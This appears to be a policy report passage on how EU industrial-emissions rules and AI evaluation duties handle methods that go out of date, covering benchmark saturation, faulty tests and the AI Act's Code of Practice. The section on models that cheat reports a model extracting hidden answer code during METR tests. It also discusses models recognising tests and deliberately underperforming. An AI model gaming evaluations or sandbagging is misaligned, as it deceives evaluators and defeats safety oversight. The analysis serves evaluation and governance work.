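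Replacing a blast furnace with direct reduction on hydrogen would almost certainly qualify, while installing a better dust filter would not. Direct reduction on natural gas is a harder case, because it still produces carbon dioxide and the directive sets no percentage for "extremely substantial".

The operator has to accept three conditions:

- The permit describes the transformation, the emission levels and resource efficiency it will achieve, and a timeline with milestones.
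- The operator reports its progress to the authority every year.
- The authority makes sure that the plant causes no significant pollution in the meantime.

If the company is closing the plant and will finish replacing it within eight years of the conclusions, the authority may leave the old permit unchanged. Member states must tell the Commission at least once a year which extensions and waivers they have granted.

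The transformation plan is indicative, but the authority can enforce these commitments because they are in the permit. Under the 2024 text, an operator gets the extra time only for a transformation set out in its plan.

Article 27e adds up to four years to the revision lag for a plant that uses it. On the four-year projection for steel, the new limits would apply in April 2039, when the measurements behind them would be twelve to fifteen years old. Until then the plant could operate under limits from the 2012 conclusions. It is unclear how a waiver until 2039 fits with the final date of 1 September 2036 for the strictest-level requirement.

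If new conditions cut the permitted dust of the sinter plant in the previous section's example from 120 tonnes a year to 40, four more years at the old limit would allow it to emit 320 tonnes more than a competitor that complied in 2035. If the company then closed the sinter plant because its new direct reduction plant didn't need one, it would avoid the 40 tonnes a year that the competitor still emitted. The company would need eight years, until 2047, to make up for the extra dust, and longer if we count dust from the new plant.

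That trade-off may still be worthwhile, because the main gain is in carbon dioxide. It would also make little sense to force a company to buy a filter in 2035 for a plant that it will demolish in 2039. The trade-off is bad only if the company takes the extra time and then doesn't rebuild. Article 27e doesn't specify what happens if an operator misses a milestone. Missing one would presumably breach the permit, but an authority could find it hard to punish a company whose hydrogen supplier had gone bankrupt.

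### What the omnibus would change

An omnibus is a proposal, or a set of proposals, that amends several laws at once. According to the European Parliament's *Proposal for a regulation amending the EU Batteries Regulation*, the Commission presented six proposals on environmental law together on 10 December 2025. One of them, procedure 2025/0394, would amend the IED and the rules on waste and medium-sized combustion plants. The Commission presented it as part of an effort to cut companies' administrative costs by 25%.

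Governments agreed their position on 24 June 2026. The table compares the two texts with the law in force.

| Subject | Law in force | Commission, December 2025 | Council, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation plans | first due by 30 June 2030 | deleted | deleted |
| Extra time under Article 27e | for a transformation set out in the plan | kept, without the plan | kept, without the plan |
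| Deadline for the EMS | 1 July 2027 | 1 July 2030 | 1 July 2030 |
| External audit of the EMS | by 1 July 2027, then at least every three years | deleted | deleted, but states may require it for uncertified systems |
| Inventory of hazardous substances | part of the EMS | deleted | narrower version in a new Article 14b |
| Publishing the EMS online | required | required | deleted |

Both institutions remove the plan from Article 27e by deleting a few words. The conditions on the permit, annual reports and pollution stay the same. Operators who want more time would therefore still have to commit to a timeline, which the public could read because authorities must put permits online. Other operators would no longer have to explain their intentions.

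The 2024 reform's transformation plans would have made operators of every energy-intensive plant look further ahead, while Article 27e gives some plants longer to comply. The Commission and the Council would drop the plans and keep the longer deadline.

The Council of the European Union is stricter than the Commission on hazardous substances. Under its position, operators would still have to list substances that are of very high concern or already restricted under EU chemicals law, if the plant is likely to emit them in significant quantities. They would also have to assess the risks and look for safer alternatives, but would only have to keep the documents available for the authority. The Council is more lenient on publication and would drop the duty to put information from the environmental management system (EMS) online. It would also accept a system certified under the international standard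 ISO 14001, or under the EU's voluntary scheme EMAS, without further proof that it meets the directive's list of contents.

Some of the other changes would help new techniques. Both texts would delete the word "pig" from the entry on iron and steel, so that it clearly covers direct reduction plants. The Commission and the Council also want to change two combustion rules that lawmakers wrote with older techniques in mind.

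The first concerns hydrogen, which produces no carbon dioxide when burned but more nitrogen oxides than natural gas. The limits in the directive's annex don't allow for this. Under the proposal, certain limits would no longer apply to combustion plants whose gas contains more than 20% hydrogen by volume. Instead, a plant's annual nitrogen oxide emissions could not exceed what it could have emitted with natural gas. The Council would require the permit to state that amount in tonnes.

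The other rule concerns burning fuel in air with added oxygen, which makes the carbon dioxide easier to capture. This produces less waste gas, so the same quantity of pollutant is more concentrated. If a plant emits 10 grams of dust in 1,000 cubic metres of gas, the concentration is 10 milligrams per cubic metre. If extra oxygen cuts the gas to 250 cubic metres, the concentration rises to 40 milligrams per cubic metre, although the plant emits no more dust. The proposal would let authorities adjust the calculation.

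These limits are in the directive itself, so no BREF review can correct them. The changes were still not law a year after the Commission proposed them.

The proposal would also take organic poultry farms out of the directive and stop counting unweaned piglets towards a farm's size. The Council adds young hens, which the 2024 amendment had left out by mistake.

### The case for and against deletion

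The Commission says it wants to drop the plans to simplify requirements and reduce administrative work. It estimates that all its IED changes together would save €100 million, but gives no separate figure for the plans. The IED covers more than 75,000 factories and farms, so the average saving is about €1,300 each. The average for factories must be higher, because farms don't need an EMS under these rules, but only part of that saving comes from dropping the plans.

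The argument that the plans duplicate other work is plausible, since large companies already report on sustainability and the directive's preamble describes the plans as a way to carry out those reporting duties at plant level. But Article 27d already lets an operator refer to existing documents and cover several plants in one plan, so a company that has done the work elsewhere would have little to add. The duty would create the most new work for companies that had never planned this far ahead, and it could also make the most difference to them.

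The weakness of the duty is a better argument for deletion. Nobody has to follow the plan, and the auditor doesn't assess whether it makes sense. A cautious company would publish general statements, since a detailed plan could alarm workers at a site the company might close or reveal to competitors where it will invest. The Commission also reports that stakeholders expected a shortage of auditors for the EMS, and the same auditors would have to check the plans.

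Nobody had written a transformation plan under the directive when the Commission proposed to abolish the requirement. The Commission accepted that it could not evaluate the recent reforms because "too little time has passed". It also did not prepare an impact assessment, arguing that there was little choice about how to solve the problems. But it could have postponed the plans, just as it proposed to postpone the environmental management system by three years, or required them only from the largest emitters.

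The Commission's call for evidence on the whole package drew 190,998 contributions, 99.3% of them from citizens, who urged the EU to enforce its existing laws. Response counts this high usually reflect organised campaigns, and the Commission's summary doesn't mention transformation plans, so the responses are weak evidence of how much the public supports requiring them. Companies complained more generally about obligations they considered too prescriptive and of no added value.

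Dropping the plans looks like a moderate loss. They would not have directly affected any emission limit, and many would probably have been vague. But they would have shown authorities, in one place and at one time, which plants were likely to close, be rebuilt or stay as they were. No other part of the 2024 reform requires this information from operators who are not asking for extra time.

### The negotiations by late 2026

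Parliament and the Council must agree on the same text to remove the plans from the law. Parliament's environment committee discussed the package with the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, on 19 January 2026. It is unclear whether Parliament had settled its position on the industrial emissions proposal by December.

On 25 November, Parliament did adopt its position on another proposal from the package, which would speed up environmental assessments of building projects. According to cash.ch's *EU-Parlament befürwortet Lockerung von Umweltvorgaben*, Parliament wants to limit assessments to 300 days, with up to 60 more in exceptional cases. The position passed by about 100 votes. The Social Democrats and many liberals voted against the whole text because the centre-right European People's Party had backed an amendment from a group further to the right.

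Environmental groups condemned the vote in the European Environmental Bureau's *Weber’s EPP continues its crusade against nature, with the far right’s help* (2026) and expected a provisional agreement with the Council in early 2027. The vote did not concern transformation plans, but a Parliament with this majority seems unlikely to insist on keeping them when both the Commission and the Council want to drop them.

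Article 27d remains in force until the EU changes the law, and governments still have to write it into national law. It is unclear whether the Commission adopted the delegated act on the plans' contents by its 30 June deadline. The Commission had little reason to, because six months earlier it had proposed giving up its power to do so. Without that act, auditors would have no criteria for checking a plan.

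Operators can reasonably wait before starting on a transformation plan. The proposal would give member states 24 months to change their national laws. If the amendment came into force in mid-2027, they would have until mid-2029, a year before the first plans are due. The environmental management system (EMS) is more urgent because current law requires it, including a chemicals inventory and a first audit, by 1 July 2027.

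## How quickly AI evaluation methods go out of date

Inspectors in 2035 will measure dust from a sinter plant much as inspectors did in 2011, so the two figures will be comparable. AI evaluators have no method as stable. In 2026, the best models got nearly full marks on tests that the previous year's best models had mostly failed, and evaluators kept finding faults in the tests.

To evaluate a model, the evaluator picks a set of tasks, decides what counts as success, and limits how many tokens, or pieces of text, the model may use. The evaluator also connects the model to a scaffold (or harness), which is software that gives the model tools and feeds back the result of each step. A score therefore describes one model in one set-up on one set of tasks. Developers release new models every few months, and a new model may need a different scaffold. It may also have seen the test during training,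 because many tests are public.

The table shows how long four well-known tests lasted.

| Test | Start | Trouble | Time between | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | August 2024 | February 2026 | 18 months | faulty tasks, answers in training data |
| SWE-bench Pro (coding), as OpenAI's recommended replacement | February 2026 | July 2026 | about 5 months | faulty tasks |
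| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | July 2025 | September 2026 | 14 months | saturation |
| METR's enlarged set of software tasks | January 2026 | May 2026 | just over 3 months | too few long tasks |

For the coding tests, "trouble" means that OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, stopped recommending them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned only about results for the strongest models, and its tasks still worked for weaker ones.

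### Saturation

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. On the day Epoch announced Tier 4, the best model had solved 3 of the 48 problems (6.25%), according to the Manifold prediction market page *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved six. By spring 2026 the record was 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

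In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on a company website. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98%. LLM Reference, a site that collects test results, lists 100% for GPT-6.1 Sol in a run that Epoch started on 29 September. These scores come from a second, corrected version of the problem set. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Epoch had found faults in two of the original problems by January 2026. The early and late scores are not strictly comparable, but corrections can't plausibly explain a rise from three problems to nearly all of them.

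Tier 4 is now saturated, so it can no longer be used to distinguish the best models. It seemed to have plenty of room left at 38%, but about half a year later it had almost none.

For Epoch's next test, *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Astra solved two (3%) on a budget of $300 per problem. Models can't have memorised the answers, since there were none, but any published solution will spoil that problem for later models. The test is also so hard that it can hardly rank the weaker models. Its design would be difficult to copy for tests of dangerous capabilities, because a public list of unfixed security holes would help attackers.

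### Tasks that are too short

METR's main measure, the time horizon, has no maximum score. It is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that a model completes in half of its attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays experienced professionals to attempt most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which gives the probability of success for any task length. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon usually needs much less than two hours to do a two-hour task.

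A simplified version of the curve shows why METR needs tasks that the models fail. In this version, the probability of success on a task of length *t* is *h* / (*h* + *t*), where *h* is the time horizon. A model that completes 80% of eight-hour tasks has a horizon of 32 hours, and one that completes 90% has a horizon of 72 hours. METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. The difference between 80% and 90% was therefore about three tasks, so a little luck could have doubled the estimated horizon.

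METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In early March, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, called the task set "nearly saturated" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January, her median forecast for the end of the year had been 24 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that METR could tell that the new Claude was better than earlier models but not by how much, so nobody knew whether progress had accelerated. On 8 May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long.

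The times humans take on the tasks are uncertain too. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for this could lower the time horizons of the best models by about 30%, though it could not rule out a reduction of 60% or none at all. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR enlarged its task set, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, mainly because the tasks had changed.

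On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon of the best models would have more than tripled in the six months between METR's warning and its update.

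Models could help to write new tests faster, but they are not yet good at it. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design evaluations and that its staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. Meanwhile, the models may be improving faster. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If other developers' models did the same, a test that would have lasted 18 months at the old rate would last nine and a half. This is only a rough guide, because the finding covers one company and itself depends on benchmarks.

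### Faults that surface late

OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified in 2024 as part of its work on the risks of its own models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the ability to complete software tasks was a key part of how it defined "Medium" risk from autonomous models. Each problem comes from a real fault in open-source software, and the model must write a fix that passes hidden automated tests. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, three engineers to each, and OpenAI kept 500.

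By early 2026, scores on SWE-bench Verified had almost stopped rising. They rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems. Some tests required a particular function name that the instructions never mentioned, so correct fixes that used another name failed. Others checked for repairs to faults that the instructions had left out.

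That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole test. A flawless programmer who had never seen the answers would therefore have struggled to score much above 84%, and the best models had already reached 81%. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems, so the true share of faulty ones may be higher.

OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on the software's release notes. Memorised answers inflate a model's score and unfair checks lower it, by amounts that differ between models, so no fixed adjustment can correct the scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the test "Flawed".

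In the same announcement, on 23 February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that advice in July after an audit led it to estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken, according to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, at least ten points of that 80.3% must have come from broken ones. Some of those tasks had checks so weak that incomplete fixes could pass.

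OpenAI used AI agents in this audit to search for faulty tasks, and thinks such flaws are easier to find than they were a short time ago. The agents and a researcher who reviewed their work marked 200 tasks as broken, while engineers marked 249. Better models may therefore help evaluators find faults sooner. They also make it more likely that someone will find faults in a test after it has become a standard and is awkward to change.

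### Different scores in different set-ups

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar computer games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9%. The lower score came from a standard harness that runs every company's model under the same conditions and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The higher score came from a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations, as OpenAI had designed the model to do.

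The results also depended on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed. In the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, with its best result at the maximum reasoning setting. In the other harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. Someone who used only the second harness would have concluded that the test could no longer measure Astra's progress, even though its standard scores left much room for improvement.

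Both scores are valid, but they measure different things. The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies. The higher score is more relevant to dangerous capabilities, since anyone who wants to misuse a model will use whatever set-up works best. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels each.

Infrastructure can also affect results. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the research group CAIS, describes several problems that the group found in the evaluation framework during its first large runs and then fixed. CAIS checked its set-up by reproducing scores that OpenAI had published for GPT-5.4.

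### Models that cheat or recognise a test

Before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-2026, METR (2026) began to measure its time horizon and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. An evaluator can count a cheating attempt as a success, count it as a failure or discard it, and each choice gives a different time horizon. The evaluator can also miss some of the cheating. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post.

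Cheating leaves traces in the record of a run, but it is harder to notice when a model behaves differently because it realises it is being tested. Researchers have found since 2025 that leading models can tell tests from ordinary use much more often than chance, although they make many mistakes. This matters most for tests of what a model *tends* to do, where good behaviour may not carry over to real use. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which would falsely reassure the evaluator, and adding more tasks of the same sort would not reveal the problem.

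### Hacking and biology

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates AI models' time horizons for hacking tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program. In November 2025 it estimated that these time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. Over a year, the length of tasks that models can handle grows about 2.8 times at the first rate and 5.9 times at the second. An evaluator who used the first estimate to design tasks that would stay difficult for a year would have made them about half as long as the second estimate required.

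AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth every time after AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare models over time, and accepts that the results understate what the models can do.

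AISI also has two simulated attacks on the networks of small companies. A newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the harder one, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI had already published results for an earlier version, so an evaluation can go out of date even while the model's name stays the same. AISI is building harder simulations, with defences that respond to an attack.

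Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, another hacking test. According to noze, it scored only 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The model may have known the old vulnerabilities from its training, or the new ones may be harder. Either way, the rebuilt test is still useful to evaluators.

Biology is harder to test because the main worry is whether a model could help an untrained person do dangerous laboratory work. Knowledge tests are quick but no longer very useful for this. Experts with a doctorate or similar experience scored 38% on the biology questions AISI uses, and the best models now score far higher. AISI notes that knowledge alone does not match the help a researcher gives in the laboratory, so it also tests whether models can write protocols and solve practical problems.

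A randomised trial with novices in a real laboratory is better evidence, but it takes months. One such trial ran in mid-2025, and its results came out in February 2026. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about three hours on software tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 had reached roughly 12 hours by the time the results came out. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, and software time horizons don't measure ability in biology, but the models in the trial were clearly no longer the best available by then.

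How long a result stays useful also depends on whether the model succeeded or failed. If a model has broken into a simulated network, later models can very probably do it too. But if a model failed to break in, or gave novices little help, that is weak evidence about any model released afterwards. Developers usually rely on such failures to show that a new model is safe enough to release, so the evidence that matters most for release goes out of date first.

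### What goes out of date slowly

Many principles of good test design have hardly changed. When OpenAI reviewed the original SWE-bench problems in 2024, it looked for checks that rejected correct answers and instructions that left out requirements. In 2026 it found the same two faults in the set it had reviewed, and again in SWE-bench Pro. The principles were sound, but reviewers had trouble applying them to problems that programmers had written for other purposes. OpenAI now recommends having experienced developers write tasks specifically for testing and keeping tests out of training data.

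The procedure for getting a model to do its best, which evaluators call elicitation, also ages slowly. METR first tries a model on a small set of practice tasks, picks a scaffold that suits it and fixes any failures that have nothing to do with ability. It then measures the model on a separate, larger set. Afterwards it checks whether the model had enough tokens, searches by hand and with software for cheating, and has several people review suspicious runs. This takes at least one to two weeks. Evaluators could follow the same steps with future models, but a rule requiring a particular scaffold or 2.5 million tokens might be wrong within a year.

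Readers can interpret a score only if the evaluator reports the model version, scaffold, token limit and number of attempts. AISI, for example, explains that one of its results means Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if those tasks resemble the ones in its set.

Basic statistics will not go out of date. Evaluators should repeat each task, publish confidence intervals and check whether a trend depends on a single model. AISI did the last check by leaving out one model at a time, and its February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Careful evaluators can still make mistakes, and in March 2026 METR had to correct a calculation error that affected its published horizons.

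Critics' more basic objection is that careful methods can still measure the wrong thing. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's software tasks are too artificial to tell us much about real jobs, and that the people whose times it used are a small and biased sample. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's results with what happens inside companies and finds a large and growing gap. His best evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which reports that the company's agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, far less than a working week. In March, they completed 23%.

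The two figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. METR's experts start a task without knowing the project, much like a new employee, whereas OpenAI's researchers know theirs well and would need less time. METR has never claimed that its horizons apply to all work. In a January list of the measure's limitations, METR (2026) noted that horizons for tasks on a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Witkin and Naam are right that a time horizon is a poor forecast of how much work a model can take over, but it remains useful for comparing models on the same tasks, as long as some of the tasks are too hard for them.

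METR used to choose tasks that a computer could score automatically, which makes tests cheaper, faster and more consistent. Models have since become very good at such tasks, partly because developers can train them on anything a computer can check. METR's November update therefore includes work that people have to judge, such as scoring philosophical arguments, where the models still did worse than humans. A careful rule-maker in 2025 might well have required automatic scoring in every evaluation. By the end of 2026, that rule would have excluded some of the few tasks on which the best models still clearly fell short.

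## How AI laws and codes try to keep evaluation duties current

AI legislation contains very little about testing methods. The EU requires evaluations that reflect the "state of the art", a legal phrase that ties a duty to the best current practice without specifying it. The EU leaves most of the detail to a voluntary code, while California leaves it largely to developers.

### The duty in the AI Act

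The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its evaluation duties fall on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the companies that put the most capable models on the EU market. Article 55(1)(a), reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires a provider to evaluate its model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The provider must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm.

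An evaluation protocol is hard to keep both "standardised" and "state of the art". It becomes standard once many people have agreed on it, and by then the best evaluators may be using newer methods. The coding test SWE-bench Verified, for example, was still widely used when its faults became known.

The Act also sets a threshold that can go out of date. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, the Commission may change this threshold by delegated act as the technology develops, without a new law from Parliament and the Council. In Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who drafted the safety part of the EU's code warned in July 2025 that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few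 years, although they had written their text for 5 to 15 companies. A year later, the European Commission still gave the threshold as 10^25. It had not changed in two years, although few parts of EU law are easier to change.

### What the Code of Practice fixes

Article 56 gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, the task of encouraging codes of practice. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* took about a year to write. The Commission launched the process in July 2024 and appointed 13 independent experts to lead it. They consulted more than 1,400 participants over three rounds and received over 1,600 written submissions. The drafting was due to end in May 2025 (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission received the final version on 10 July (European Commission, *General-Purpose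 AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025), about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, and the Commission focuses on whether they follow it. Other companies have to show compliance in another way, for instance by analysing the gaps between their own measures and the Code's, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Code is therefore the benchmark for them too.

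The evaluation duties are in the safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Signatories promise "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations", including open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. An appendix sets out what this involves:

- The results must be valid inside the test and a fair guide to behaviour outside it, and other researchers must be able to reproduce them.
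- Elicitation must at least match what the people who might misuse the model could achieve, and must reflect the tools the model will have in ordinary use.
- Evaluators need enough time, computing power and access, including access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.
- Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the company searched early and found none, or the model is no riskier than one already assessed.

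The chapter prescribes no particular test, pass mark, scaffold or token limit, which is sensible given how the tests of 2025 and 2026 fared. A company following the appendix in July 2025 could have used METR's software tasks, then replaced them with longer ones by late 2026 without any change to the appendix's wording.

Parts of the chapter could still go out of date. It lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Whether a company assessed a fifth risk would depend on its own search for risks until the list was amended. Companies must also protect their models against, at a minimum, outside attackers roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. As AI models get better at hacking, the same money will buy a more capable attack.

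### When a developer has to look again

The chapter requires each signatory developer to assess every 12 months whether its safety framework, the document that describes how it manages systemic risks, is still adequate and whether the company has followed it. For its most capable models, the developer must also send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months. This report covers the evaluations, their results and why the company considers the risks acceptable.

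Six months is short by regulatory standards, but SWE-bench Pro lasted about that long as OpenAI's recommended coding test. A purely periodic duty could therefore leave a bad test in use for most of the period. For this reason, Samwald and colleagues added events that require an earlier update, including any development that seriously undermines completed evaluations or materially improves the available methods.

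Suppose a developer had argued in April 2026 that its model was safe because the model's time horizon was only about 20 hours. On 8 May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The developer would then have had reasonable grounds to think its argument no longer held, and would have had to update its report without waiting for October.

The deadline for such an update is only "a reasonable amount of time", but if the developer itself changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. A six-monthly update doesn't have to include new tests, since signatories need not repeat parts of an assessment that are still appropriate. The company first decides which parts those are, and the AI Office can question its decision afterwards.

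A company can skip the six-monthly update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed. This exemption makes more sense for a dust filter than for an AI model, because better elicitation methods can reveal abilities the model already had. The event-based duty should cover this case, but only if the company notices the better method and accepts that it matters.

### Who decides what the state of the art is

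The chapter's glossary defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is whatever the providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risks "at any given point in time". The meaning of both terms can therefore change without an amendment, but the definitions don't identify anyone who can determine where the forefront is on a given day.

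The developer first decides which evaluation methods to use. It must record why it relied on a particular method and give the AI Office its reasons on request. In its Model Report, it must explain how it ran and scored each evaluation and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant one. Because the AI Office receives the reports of all signatories, it can see whether one developer is using methods that another has abandoned, which no single developer can do.

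The weakest point is probably the exemption for a "similarly safe or safer" model. A company can avoid some duties, including outside evaluation, if its new model scores no higher than an already assessed one on state-of-the-art, lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. If both models score 98% on a saturated test, the new one meets this condition even if it is far more capable. The company must also have no other reason to think the new model is riskier, and must allow a safety margin for measurement errors. One could argue that a saturated test is by definition not state of the art, but a company that wants the exemption has little reason to raise that argument.

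A different problem arises when the best available method is poor. The chapter asks signatories to minimise the risk that a model deliberately underperforms in tests, but nobody has a reliable way to rule this out. A developer could therefore comply fully, using the most advanced technique, and still be wrong about its model. The Code addresses this by requiring signatories to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for weak elicitation and for the accuracy of similar past assessments, so in principle a weaker test should lead to more caution, though signatories decide how much more.

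### The Code's own review

The AI Office has promised to review the Code at least every two years. The drafters had asked for regular reviews at about this interval, so that the rules would be predictable for companies. They also wanted emergency updates that could take effect immediately in "very rare and exceptional cases", and they asked the Commission to present a mechanism for updates together with the Code. In its answers to common questions, the Commission presents no such mechanism and writes only that the AI Office "may propose a streamlined process" for reviews. *From Code to Compliance*, by the think tank interface, lists the missing mechanism among the things on which the Code's success would depend.

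Two years from publication is July 2027. If the AI Office started revising only then, and the revision took as long as the original drafting, the new text would appear in July 2028, three years after the first. This projection is pessimistic, because the drafters thought a review could be lighter than the first drafting, but even a six-month review would mean a gap of two and a half years.

A new text would not automatically bind existing signatories. The European Commission would send them the update and invite them to sign it, and a company may withdraw its signature at any time. The Commission can press a company that stays with the old version by asking it for more information, but a demanding revision could lose signatories.

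By late November 2026, 16 months after the Code was published, there was no sign of a revised version. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) covers that month's meetings of the Act's advisory bodies and the Commission's enforcement work but does not mention one. The promised two years had not yet passed.

Guidance has moved faster than the text. The companies that signed the Code meet the AI Office in a taskforce, which held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office explained there that developers can analyse how people use a model as part of the monitoring they must do after release, and that the findings feed into the risk assessment. It also said that companies may rely on marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. These clauses let a developer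 accept more risk because comparable models are already available elsewhere. The AI Office published its account on 3 August, 17 days after the meeting.

On 28 October the Commission published a longer interpretation, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). It covers the part of the chapter on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk, and includes a detailed checklist. The document is useful to a compliance department but doesn't help an evaluator choose a test. The Commission could probably publish a similar document on elicitation or saturated benchmarks within months, without anyone having to sign the Code again.

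Such guidance requires staff who follow the field. In 2025 the drafters complained that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to scan the AI frontier, and asked for a foresight unit and for 100 people in the AI safety unit. The AI Office now at least reports on the subject, and in November 2026 it presented a review of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's advisory forum. But a month earlier, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) still reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

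Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules. By November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups and researchers urged the EU to go further if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check evaluation results. Without it, "state of the art" could come to mean whatever the most respected developers say they do.

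### Standards that arrived too late

Under the AI Act, codes of practice are a stopgap. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the Code as a tool for complying with the Act while outside bodies develop technical standards. A harmonised standard is a specification that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, and a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the law.

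Standards for a different part of the Act, its rules on "high-risk" AI systems, have already been late. These systems include software for selecting job applicants or judging borrowers' credit. Their providers face a long list of duties, and harmonised standards were meant to show them how to comply. In 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The duties were due to start in August 2026.

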